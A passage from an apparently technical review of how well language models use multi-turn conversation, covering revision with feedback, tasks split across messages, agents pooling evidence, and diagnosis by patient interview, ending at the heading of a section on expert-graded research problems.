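Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the problem. On a sample of cases from real conversations, its agreement with human annotators had a kappa of only 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the figures for real conversations are uncertain. Kappa was 0.81 for the planted errors, such as removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. The result for planted errors is therefore better evidence that feedback helps, though the mistakes are artificial.

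Model judges can also hide the benefit of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the real cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked the judge which of the two revisions was better. It chose the one with the fix only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. A benchmark that relies on such preferences could make it look as if users' feedback makes answers worse.

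### The grading criteria

RefineBench directly compares revising alone with revising when given the criteria. Before revising, the model received the complete checklist in one condition and the items its last answer had failed in another.

| What the model received before revising | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fifth answer | Llama 3.1 70B, fifth answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the criteria | 31.3% | 4.6% |
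| The full checklist | 75.8% | 48.2% |
| The items it had failed | 94.7% | 69.7% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models can improve their answers but struggle to identify what needs fixing. In a further test that supports this, models given only half of the checklist corrected those items but still had trouble with the rest.

But the checklists often give the model more than a description of a good answer. For most problems, language models wrote the checklist from the reference answer, and the researchers then reviewed it. In one problem, a marble jumps at random along a row of numbered bins until it lands on either a torch at bin 2024 or a portal at bin 2025, and the task is to find the probability that it reaches the portal first. The key insight is that this probability is constant across the bins below these two and constant across the bins above them. The checklist gives the model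 most of the method, because its items include recognising that the probability is linear or constant away from the portal and torch, and solving equations for the bins up to 2023 and from 2026 onwards.

Part of the improvement must therefore come from new information about the solution, but the experiment doesn't show how much. Huang and colleagues found the same problem with the writing task from 2023, where moving the extra instructions into the opening prompt removed the advantage of refinement. The equivalent control here would put the checklist in the first message and grade the first answer. Gemini's scores suggest that this would produce most of the gain, since it went from 29.5% to 70.7% in its first revision with the checklist and gained only five more points over the next three.

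The list of failed items provides even more information, because it also includes a verdict on the answer. The same judge, GPT-4.1, supplies this list and grades the next version. It agreed with human experts on about 90% of a sample of items, so some revisions may score higher because of the judge's errors without improving the answer. With this feedback, Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4%. GPT-5 reached only 79.0%, although its unaided first answers had been better than Claude's.

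### A critique written with the solution in view

Jiang and colleagues gave models feedback that came close to a tutor's. A critic, GPT-4.1 mini, read the model's attempts and the correct answer, along with a worked solution if the test supplied one. It explained which step was wrong and how to proceed, without revealing the answer, and software masked the final answer if the critic mentioned it. The model had up to ten rounds to correct itself.

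Critiques helped much more than only marking answers wrong. Llama 4 Maverick solved 14 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME when told only that its answers were wrong, and 22 when given critiques. On GPQA, critiques raised its score from about 86% to 96.5%. Both methods allowed the same number of tries and stopped at the first right answer, so this comparison isolates the effect of the feedback's content better than a comparison with a single-turn score would.

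The models still fell short of what Jiang and colleagues call the target accuracy, the score an ideal model would get by making full use of the feedback. The target allows for faulty critiques. Even the best models remained 15 to 25 points below it on AIME and 3 to 8 points below on GPQA. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

Another model, o4-mini, classified the causes of error in the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of its classifications. On MMLU-Pro, o4-mini attributed 64.6% of the remaining errors to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback and 28.0% to poor feedback. On AIME, it attributed all of them to Claude.

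Jiang and colleagues call this failure "feedback resistance", but the term covers two problems. A model may ignore a correction, or it may accept the correction but be unable to carry out the next step. The second problem seems likely in one of their artificial tasks, which applied the rules of base-16 multiplication to ordinary five-digit numbers. No model scored above 20% after ten rounds, although both versions of Claude 3.7 came close to a perfect score on ordinary multiplication.

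Part of the problem was that the models repeated answers. Raising the temperature from round to round made the answers more varied but brought little improvement. Drawing 25 answers at a time and discarding any that the model had already tried worked better. On multiple-choice tests, some of that gain could come from ruling out options, which helps even a blind guesser. The method also helped on tests without options, though the models still didn't reach the target.

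Resistance to feedback showed no clear link to the model's confidence in its first answer, the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models got stuck on largely different questions, so passing an unsolved problem to a second model might help more than giving the first one another critique.

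## Experiments that give the same task in one message or in several

Feedback on an answer can bring new information, but it also makes the conversation longer, which may itself affect the model. Researchers can isolate that effect by splitting a task that fits in one message across several. Together, the messages contain the same information as the single message, so an ideal reader would do equally well either way.

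### Cutting up an instruction

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one, the model must work out how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add, one at a time, that he is fighting his sister, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

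GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It has all the pieces, selects the one that best fits the conversation so far, and rewords it. The tested model can reply however it likes and isn't told that more pieces are coming. The conversation ends when the model gives a right answer or the pieces run out. On tasks with right and wrong answers, this rule favours the conversation over the single message, because the model can make several attempts and only one has to match the answer key.

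Splitting an instruction into pieces could lose information, so a control condition gives the model all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list. The table shows the scores of GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested.

| Task | Original message | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
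| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Grade-school math | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Over 15 models and six tasks, the bulleted list kept 95.1% of the original score, while the conversation lowered it by an average of 39% in relative terms, which would take a score of 90 to about 55. Every model scored lower in the conversation on every task. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about as large a share of its score as the small Llama 3.1 8B, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to lower scores.

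### Best case and spread

Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times in each condition, which let them split the fall in performance into lower aptitude and higher unreliability. A model's aptitude on an instruction is the 90th percentile of its ten scores, roughly what it achieves in a good run. Its unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between a good run and a bad one. In conversation, average aptitude fell by 16% and average unreliability rose by 112%, leaving good and bad runs of the same instruction about 50 points apart.

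Suppose a model solves nine of ten problems every time when it gets each problem in one message, and its average drops from 90% to 60% when each problem is split across several messages. If it solves six problems every time and the other four never, its aptitude has fallen to 60 and its unreliability is still zero. If it solves each of the original nine in six or seven runs out of ten, its aptitude is still 90 but its unreliability has risen to 90. The measured results were much closer to the second case.

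Aptitude is a lenient measure when every score is either 0 or 100, because two successes in ten runs are enough for full marks. The small loss of aptitude therefore means the model still finds the answer in some conversations, though a user without an answer key may not know which ones.

Reducing the randomness of the output doesn't solve the unreliability in conversation, where a small difference in an early reply can change the replies that follow. At temperature 0, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 points to 2.8 on the original messages but stayed at around 30 in conversation, even when the simulated user also ran at temperature 0.

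### From an early guess to a wrong final answer

The snowball problem shows how splitting a task across messages can lead to a wrong answer. After the user gives the rate of 20 snowballs an hour and the target of 60, the model can assume that no snowballs are lost and answer three hours. The user then adds that eight melt every hour, which reduces the net gain to 12 an hour and makes the right answer five hours. The model now has to abandon its earlier solution, but Laban and colleagues found that models tend to build on what they have already written.

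On the Python and math tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This difference may exaggerate the harm of answering early, because a conversation stops at the first right answer, so a correct first attempt always falls in the last turn.

The answers also grew longer with each attempt. Even correct programs averaged 850 characters in conversation, compared with 668 when the model received the whole instruction at once, which suggests that the longer programs contained code left over from earlier guesses. Models also used less information from the middle of the conversation. In summaries written after eight messages, 20% of citations were to documents from the last message and only 8% were to documents from the second or third.

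Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated German documents about as well when each message added two sentences as when they received the whole document at once. The models had little to revise because a new sentence rarely requires changes to the translation of an earlier one.

The best evidence that a model's earlier replies lower its scores comes from conversations that ended with a message restating all the pieces of the task. GPT-4o scored 76.6% on these, but 90.9% when it received the pieces in one message with no earlier conversation. The model had all the information it needed in a single message in both cases, so the 14-point difference must come from the earlier conversation.

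Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this more directly on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replayed 2,973 finished conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by only 2.7 points out of 100 on average. In a smaller sample, a replacement as long as the original reply had the same effect as the single word, so the gain doesn't come from a shorter context. The average gain may be small because replacing the replies also removes correct intermediate work and can leave the user's "yes" without the question it answered.

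Li and colleagues then replayed 237 failed conversations, blanking one reply at a time. At least one of these changes improved the result in 63.7% of the conversations, although most changes made no difference. On tasks with right and wrong answers, 48.4% of the failed conversations succeeded at least once. Chance could explain much of this, because each conversation had about six replays. If each replay had a one-in-ten chance of succeeding for any reason, nearly as many conversations would have succeeded at least once. Replaying the unedited conversations the same number of times would show how much of the improvement is luck.

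### Conversations around a complete question

A conversation can lower scores even when the final question is complete. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) put up to seven exchanges on related topics before a self-contained request. An older model, GPT-4, wrote all the earlier replies, so every tested model saw the same history. GPT-4.1 then judged the final reply against a fixed reference answer. GPT-5 Chat won 88.5% of these comparisons when it received the request alone and 83.5% after a conversation. GPT-5.2 went from 83.5% to 82.1%, and two of the ten models did slightly better after a conversation.

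The judge also compared each model's reply in the conversation with its reply to the request alone. It preferred the reply from the conversation less than half the time for nine of the ten models, including GPT-5 Chat (40.2%) and GPT-5.2 (47.6%). These figures measure the judge's preferences rather than correctness, and this comparison doesn't adjust for length, so some replies may have lost only because they were shorter.

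Part of the gap seems to come from training mostly on single-turn examples. When Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 artificial conversations, its win rate against its own single-turn replies rose from 30.1% to 42.9%, but its score on the academic test MMLU fell from 66.7% to 61.4%. Adding conversations at a later training stage, when the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, brought a smaller gain without that loss.

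*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions with definite answers, such as ticket prices, walking routes and train times. The models received each problem both alone and as the last question in a dialogue where they acted as a travel assistant, with the same data in both cases. Most models scored between 87% and 97% on the isolated problems and substantially lower in the dialogue. Asked for the last train to arrive before sunset, one model chose a train arriving at 9:27 pm, although its instructions gave sunset as 7:57 pm.

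A dialogue with a travel assistant differs from an isolated problem in several ways, so Kartáč and colleagues varied them one at a time. The number of turns mattered most. Spreading the isolated problem over a few turns lowered scores, and merging the dialogue into a single message raised them. Removing the assistant's software tools also helped many models. Telling the models to act as assistants lowered the scores of about half of them, even on isolated problems.

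The models also usually reasoned at length about an isolated problem before answering, but in dialogue they often gave a short answer first and justified it afterwards. The comparison therefore doesn't control for computation, and some of the loss in dialogue may come from less reasoning. Telling the models to take more time improved some scores but didn't make their replies longer. Kartáč and colleagues left out reasoning models because they consider them too slow and expensive for this kind of assistant. But an expert would use reasoning models for a hard problem, and they might lose less.

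### Newer models

Laban and colleagues' paper won an award in April 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. According to *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026), the committee discussed the paper's "dated models" but judged that its conclusions still applied to the best models. More recent tests suggest that the committee was only partly right.

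Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested nine newer models on conversations where users reveal details late, change details, or switch to a related task. The last message always completes the original benchmark task, so the original grading still works. The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy.

| How the task arrived | Grade-school math | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
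|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one message | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Two details revealed late | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Two details changed | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Two switches of task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All six of these events | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Only the row with details revealed late repeats the original experiment, because the other conversations also contain statements that no longer apply. In that row, GPT-5.5 lost 3 points on math, while GPT-4.1 lost 21 in the 2025 test. The newer test is milder because only two details arrive late, but in 2025 models did worse even when a task was split into only two pieces. GPT-5.5 lost 19 points on search, but this is probably partly noise, since there were only 100 search questions and it scored higher in the conversations with all six events, which include the same late details.

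Current models have more trouble when the user switches tasks. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 after each turn what the user now wanted, it was right at least 96% of the time after late or changed details, but only 82% of the time after two switches. With all six events, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 scored zero on software repair, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84%. Tack and colleagues attribute such large drops to agents using up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, so the zeros are weak evidence about reasoning.

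Li and colleagues also repeated the original test, which splits an instruction across several messages. How far scores fell in conversation depended on both the task and the model, and a high single-turn score didn't predict a small drop. In about a third of 2,989 pairings of a model with an instruction, the model succeeded with the whole message and failed in conversation, or scored at least 10 points lower on tasks that give partial credit. This count excludes pairings where the model did better in conversation. They limited replies to 1,000 tokens, which leaves little room for working through a problem.

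More thinking now seems to help in multi-turn tasks. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports that turning on thinking raised scores on a multi-turn benchmark by 7.1 to 14.0 points in five model families, and that the gains were smallest where the model had to avoid acting too early. Thinking also improves many single-turn scores, so this doesn't prove that the gap between single-turn and multi-turn scores has narrowed.

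### Restating the task and condensing the history

Restating the task is the simplest remedy. Laban and colleagues tested two versions on the four tasks with right and wrong answers.

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Each new piece, with all earlier ones repeated | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One piece per message, then all of them repeated at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |
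| All pieces in one message, with no earlier conversation | 84.4% | 90.9% |

Repeating everything at the end recovers about half of the loss, and starting a new conversation recovers nearly all of it. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new chat. In Tack and colleagues' database test with two switches of task, restating the current request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached with a single message.

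Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MT-OSC*, object that repetition lengthens the context and that nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. Instead, they have a second model condense the history in the background, rewriting every four exchanges as one short exchange. A simple rule skips this step when the text is too dense to shorten safely.

This method greatly shortens the conversation history, but the evidence that it improves answers is weak. On math problems split across several messages, the average history shrank from 1,260 tokens to 354. With Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.7 points on the four split tasks scored as right or wrong, but the change across all ten datasets was not statistically significant (p = 0.118). GPT-5 gained 3.3% in conversations of six or more turns. Replacing the method with ordinary summaries lowered scores, and the summaries often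 omitted important user instructions.

Singh and colleagues' results also raise doubts about the size of the original fall. Without condensing, Llama 3.3 70B scored 77.0% on their cut-up database queries and 83.5% on math, whereas Laban and colleagues had measured 35.4% and 61.5% for the same model on the same kinds of task. Differences in how problems were chosen, how the simulated user worded its messages and how answers were graded could all contribute to the gap, so the 39% figure is best read as a result of one particular set-up.

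In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a mediator, a model that rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction before another model answers it. They report that this recovers much of the performance that several models lose in multi-turn conversation. In their view, an early guess is a reasonable response to an incomplete request, and the problem is that the simulated user never says the guess was wrong. They also argue that better models cannot eliminate the loss, because the conversation lacks information about what the user wants. That is true of the early messages, but the model has every piece of the request by the last one, and models do well when they get the same pieces as a list.

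### Expert problems

These experiments cannot show a benefit from new information, because the conversation never adds any. The simulated user doesn't suggest a method, point out an error or supply a missing fact from the literature. The measured losses come from the multi-turn format, and an expert's contribution has to outweigh them for a conversation to score higher than a single message.

The drop in performance may be smaller in research, where experts often state the whole problem at the start, as Dereziński and Dong did with the Kaczmarz question, so the model has no missing requirements to fill in. It can still get stuck on a bad first attempt, as Verma's small coding models did when they kept making minor edits to failed programs. A failure at the end of a long conversation is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem. Starting a few new conversations with everything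 established so far is an easy way to check.

Most of the tasks are also far easier than research. Tack and colleagues found some evidence that the loss grows with difficulty. Withholding a hint about the subject matter lowered GPT-5.5's score on database queries by 3.6% in a single message and by 9.0% in a conversation. This result comes from one model on 100 questions, and writing a database query is very different from writing a proof.

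Expert problems are also harder to split fairly. Laban and colleagues required pieces that make sense in any order, but a mathematical condition often depends on an earlier definition. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) adapts the method to questions that link several facts, and puts the pieces in order. The model that split the questions sometimes revealed an intermediate answer or turned a clue into a direct subquestion, so the researchers tightened the rules. With a proof, the same mistake could reveal which lemma to prove first, giving the conversation a hint that the single message lacked.

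Tests that split a task across several messages give a model little reason to ask good questions, because the missing information arrives whether or not it asks. Tasks that require the model to ask for that information test a different skill.

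## Experiments in which the evidence must be obtained by asking

Dialogue can add information, even for an ideal reader, when one party has facts that another lacks. In the experiments below, those facts are revealed only when someone asks for them or decides to mention them.

A low score in such a test can mean that the model never obtained the useful facts, or that it obtained them but used them poorly. Researchers can tell these apart by also testing the model with all the evidence in one message. If it does well then, it can combine the facts but has trouble obtaining them.

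### A judge who has not read the story

In an early success, Khan and colleagues (2024) held debates about a story before a judge who could not read it. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, about 45 points more than one that saw only the question and the possible answers. Judges without the story recovered 28 of those points when they heard two opposing debaters, but only 6 when they heard a single adviser, who argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half. Human judges scored 78% with the adviser and 88% with the debaters, close to the 89% or more that Khan and colleagues expected from people who had read the story.

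More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made it less accurate. Debaters found the true answer easier to defend than a false one, and this advantage grew with their skill. An adviser defending a false answer had no opponent to expose the error.

The set-up made it easy to pass evidence to the judge. Both debaters had read the whole story and wanted to bring up the passages that helped their side, so the judge didn't have to work out what to ask. Software also marked each quotation that matched the text exactly, which let the judge trust the quotations without trusting the debaters.

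### Five agents with part of the evidence each

In a test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five agents, all copies of Llama 3.1 8B, must choose among four candidates. All five see the same four facts, which favour a wrong candidate. Each also sees two of six further facts, which favour the right one. An agent that relies only on the facts it sees will usually choose wrongly, although the group has enough evidence to choose correctly.

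| Set-up, 200 questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One call that sees all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Blind guessing | 25.0% |
| Debate in which the messages concern a different question | 24.8% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Vote among five agents, no discussion | 7.7% |
| Vote over 30 answers, no discussion | 1.0% |

The debate used about as many tokens as the 30-answer vote and scored 17 points higher. But voting does especially badly here because most agents start with the same wrong answer, and more votes only make that answer more likely to win. Irrelevant messages helped even more than relevant ones, though they also used 48% more tokens. The debate may therefore have helped mostly by disrupting the agents' first answers, and only a little through the facts they exchanged.

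A single call with all the evidence was nearly always right, so the model could combine the facts when it had them. That call used about a thirtieth of the debate's tokens. In the debate, all five agents mentioned both of their private facts on only 6% of the questions. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's figures imply that an agent mentioned any given private fact about 62% of the time, but with ten such mentions to make, at least one was nearly always missing. The full set of facts may have come up on more than 6% of the questions, because some agents held the same fact.

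Early agreement made agents less likely to correct a wrong answer. In the logs, 79% of opening answers named the wrong candidate. When an agent's four peers had named the same wrong candidate, the agent dropped that answer only 4% of the time after reading their messages, compared with 63% after reading messages about another question. Agents that had facts favoring a different candidate mostly took the group's agreement as a reason to keep their answer.

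DeepSeek-R1 14B, a somewhat larger reasoning model, did no better. It answered all 50 of its questions correctly with the full evidence and none in the split version. Both models are small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of how well frontier models would pool information.

### Forecasts from deliberately divided evidence

In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.4 mini forecast the answers to 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Each question came with up to 30 documents from before the outcome was known. The researchers gave all three copies the most relevant half of the documents and split the rest among them. Each copy gave a forecast with reasons, read the others' forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again.

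The table gives each method's accuracy and its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25.

| Method | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model reasoning step by step | 0.216 | 69.9% |
| Ordinary debate | 0.202 | 73.9% |
| New method, all documents shared | 0.193 | 75.7% |
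| New method, documents divided, no discussion | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| New method, documents divided, forecasts exchanged without reasons | 0.211 | 70.4% |
| New method, documents divided, forecasts and reasons exchanged | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| The same with a third round | 0.196 | 75.7% |

Exchanging reasons made the largest difference. Agents that saw only one another's probabilities did worse than agents that didn't communicate at all, while agents that also saw the reasons did better. This makes sense if the reasons contain private evidence, because a probability alone doesn't show what the other agent has read.

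The benefit of dividing the documents is much less certain. Dividing them raised accuracy by 2.2 points, or eight questions, over sharing them all. When Li, Tao and colleagues ran the full method three times, GPT-5.4 mini averaged a Brier score of 0.189 and an accuracy of 76.7%, hardly better than the single run in which every agent saw everything. DeepSeek V3.2 gained more from discussion, going from 75.4% to 79.6%, but that comparison doesn't include a version with shared documents.

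Any one of these agents could have read all 30 documents. Dividing the documents gives the group no new information, so it can help only by keeping the agents from making the same errors or by making each agent pay attention to documents it would have skimmed. No agent in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test could have read all the evidence on its own, and neither can a doctor with a new patient.

### More turns with the same number of words

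MT-PingEval, published in February 2026, uses cooperative games to test whether two players can get the information they need from each other through conversation when having more turns does not allow them more words. Eisenstein and colleagues tested five models on 1,000 examples of each of five games, allowing between 2 and 16 turns.

In two of the games, one player describes a picture and the other picks it out from a set. Every model did worse with more turns. The main reason was that players stopped too early, even though the prompts had told them to continue until they were sure. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could take 16 turns to identify a photograph, it used fewer than four on average. Each turn allowed only 16 tokens, so the players exchanged fewer words than in the two-turn game, and they guessed before they had enough information.

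Scores rose with more turns in a game where two players each have a list of people and must find the one person on both lists. But the players mostly proposed one person after another until they hit a match. A program that proposed people at random improved in much the same way. In the 16-turn game, it beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking turned on. The extra turns gave the models more guesses, as in the "wrong, try again" experiments.

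In a fourth game, two players each see one picture and must answer a question about both. With thinking turned off, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 53.2% with two turns to 59.3% with 16. With thinking turned on, its score fell from 61.5% to 58.8%. The model without thinking probably used the conversation to do reasoning that the other version did in its thinking, in which case the gain came from more computation rather than better questions.

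Human pairs in an earlier study picked the right photograph 86% to 91% of the time, using about 60 words in total over five or six turns. The comparison with the models is rough, because the human pairs chose from a larger set of pictures, spoke aloud, had no word limit and never had to consider that no picture matched. Still, their results suggest that a short conversation is enough for this game if the players ask about the right things.

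### Diagnosing a patient by interview

Medical diagnosis is the best-studied expert task of this kind. An exam question gives the doctor the relevant symptoms and test results, but a patient in a clinic mentions only some of the symptoms, and the doctor must still choose the tests. Early studies found that models struggled to gather this information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) reports that in MediQ, a 2024 benchmark, prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. CRAFT-MD turns written cases into conversations with a simulated patient, and *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* reports that accuracy on neurosurgery board questions fell when they were converted in the same way.

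Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) presented a more optimistic picture in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interviews. The model starts with a summary of two or three sentences and can ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis. A second model holds the full case and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. The researchers also added up what the tests would cost.

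| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average cost of tests and visits |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians (on 56 of the cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in a harness, with a spending limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 in a harness, several runs combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In the harness, called MAI-DxO, one model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diseases, one picks tests that would distinguish between them, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks for mistakes. With the spending limit, o3 in the harness was about as accurate as o3 alone, at less than a third of the cost, which is good evidence that the harness made it better at choosing what to ask for.

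One patient had become intoxicated in hospital after drinking hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered poisons within the patient's reach and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything. The patient admitted drinking it, and a few tests confirmed the diagnosis at a total cost of $795.

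The physicians' score is a poor measure of what doctors can do. The physicians were generalists working on cases that a journal had chosen for their difficulty, and they could not use search engines, books or colleagues. In *AgentClinic*, a benchmark with simulated patients based on medical exam questions, three physicians averaged 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points.

### The same cases whole and by interview

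*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same 1,000 journal cases in two ways. In one, the model received the entire record in a single message. In the other, it received one sentence with the patient's age, sex and complaint, and had up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient and order tests. The patient answered only what the model asked.

They then tried to separate asking from diagnosing. GLM 5.3 Flash had done best in the interviews, so they removed the diagnoses from its transcripts and had every other model make a diagnosis from what was left.

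| Model | Whole case | Own interview | GLM's interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

Every model lost between 25 and 37 points when it had to conduct the interview itself. GPT-6 Luna was the best at diagnosing a complete case but third best by interview, so anyone choosing a model to interview patients by its single-turn score would have picked the wrong one. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) describes the same pattern with other models, including GPT-5. Success fell by about 20% on average, and some models that did better than others on complete cases did worse than them in interviews.

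The weakest models gained most from GLM's transcripts. Llama 4 Scout doubled its score, recovering 24 of the 34 points it had lost. Asking more questions would not have been enough, since GPT-6 Luna and Gemma both used nearly all of their 50 turns and their scores differed by more than 20 points.

The questions alone probably account for only part of these gains. The transcripts also contained GLM's written interpretations of scans and other images, which would help a model that reads images badly. GLM's choice of tests also shows which diseases it was testing for. A model given such a transcript therefore gets some of GLM's reasoning along with the patient's answers.

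Even with GLM's transcripts, the models scored 10 to 28 points below their results on whole cases. Ravenda and colleagues attribute this gap to evidence that GLM never obtained. Missing evidence probably explains a large part of it, because the whole record includes tests, such as biopsies, that may settle the diagnosis alone. But the models also read the transcript as a long conversation, and the experiments with cut-up instructions show that this format can lower scores even when no information is missing. Giving the models GLM's findings in one message would show how much of the loss comes from the format.

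The absolute scores depend heavily on the rules. Ravenda and colleagues counted a diagnosis as right if it named the correct type of disease, and under strict marking GLM's interview score drops from 54.4% to 36.6%. They also told the model that a test was unavailable if the original doctors had not done it. Nori and colleagues started with the same rule but found that it gave clues about which requests were off track, so they had the second model invent plausible results instead. Differences like these make it unsafe to compare o3's 78.6% with GPT-6 Luna's 47.4%, even though both sets of cases come from the same journal.

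### Knowing what to ask for

Models recognise useful evidence much better than they look for it. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, used 181 cases that a model had diagnosed correctly when it saw them whole. In one condition, the model requested facts one at a time. In the other, it first saw the whole case, without the diagnosis, and picked the most useful facts, which then went to a fresh call of the model. After three requests, the model was right in 33.1% of cases. With three facts picked in hindsight, it was right in 73.5%. After twelve, the figures were 52.5% and 77.3%. (Ling names the model as GPT-5.5 in the main text and as DeepSeek V3.2 in the appendix.)

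Wasted requests explain some of the gap. In a quarter of requests, the model asked for something it already knew, and another 16% matched nothing in the record, so three requests produced only about two new facts. But when Ling cut the hindsight list to the same number of facts, the list still led by 63.0% to 33.1%. Letting the model choose from a menu of possible requests didn't help, so the wording of its questions was not the problem. In about 65% of cases, the model failed to obtain the fact it ranked first in hindsight within six requests.

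Ling also added one missing fact to cases the model had misdiagnosed. In the 33 cases that allowed a full comparison, the top-ranked fact corrected the diagnosis 39 percentage points more often than another fact from the same case did. The model could use the right evidence as soon as it received it, even after several unhelpful answers.

The comparison is unfair, though, because the model that picked facts from the finished record already knew the test results, while a doctor who orders a blood test doesn't know whether the result will be normal. The model could also have worked out the diagnosis first and then chosen the facts that pointed to it. Part of the 40-point gap therefore comes from knowing the results, and asking better questions would not remove that part.

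The same caution applies to *DynamicDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which had five models diagnose 71 neurological patients from short videos, questions and tests. Models that chose their own tests were right in 22.5% to 46.5% of cases. When the researchers supplied the test results that had established each diagnosis, accuracy rose to between 73.2% and 93.0%. Allowing up to ten rounds of questions and tests, instead of one round of each, raised accuracy for three models and lowered it for two. GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 46.5% to 52.1%, for example, while Gemma 4 31B fell from 33.8% to 26.8%.

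The models had obtained only 16% to 29% of the decisive results on their own. But a neurologist working from the same videos obtained 18.5% of them and diagnosed 35.2% of the patients correctly. One doctor is a small sample, but the result suggests that these tests were hard for anyone to identify in advance. An experimenter who gives a model only the decisive results has used the diagnosis to choose them, so the selection itself hints at the answer.

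## Research problems graded by experts or by proof checkers

Someone who already has a proof can reveal part of it in one remark. An experimenter who knows the diagnosis can do the same by choosing which test results to show. To avoid this, the mathematicians who run the non-profit project First Proof send the AI systems no messages after posing the problems. Their first batch, in February 2026, was an informal experiment, but they ran and graded the next two themselves, in June and October.

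Each of these batches contained ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not yet published. Every system had 24 hours to work without human input, and about thirty specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them. Nature called the June batch the first test to combine research-level questions, problems outside the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

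Both batches compared harnesses with a single query to a model. This comes close to testing what exchanges between models add on expert problems when no person can pass on hints.

### The June batch

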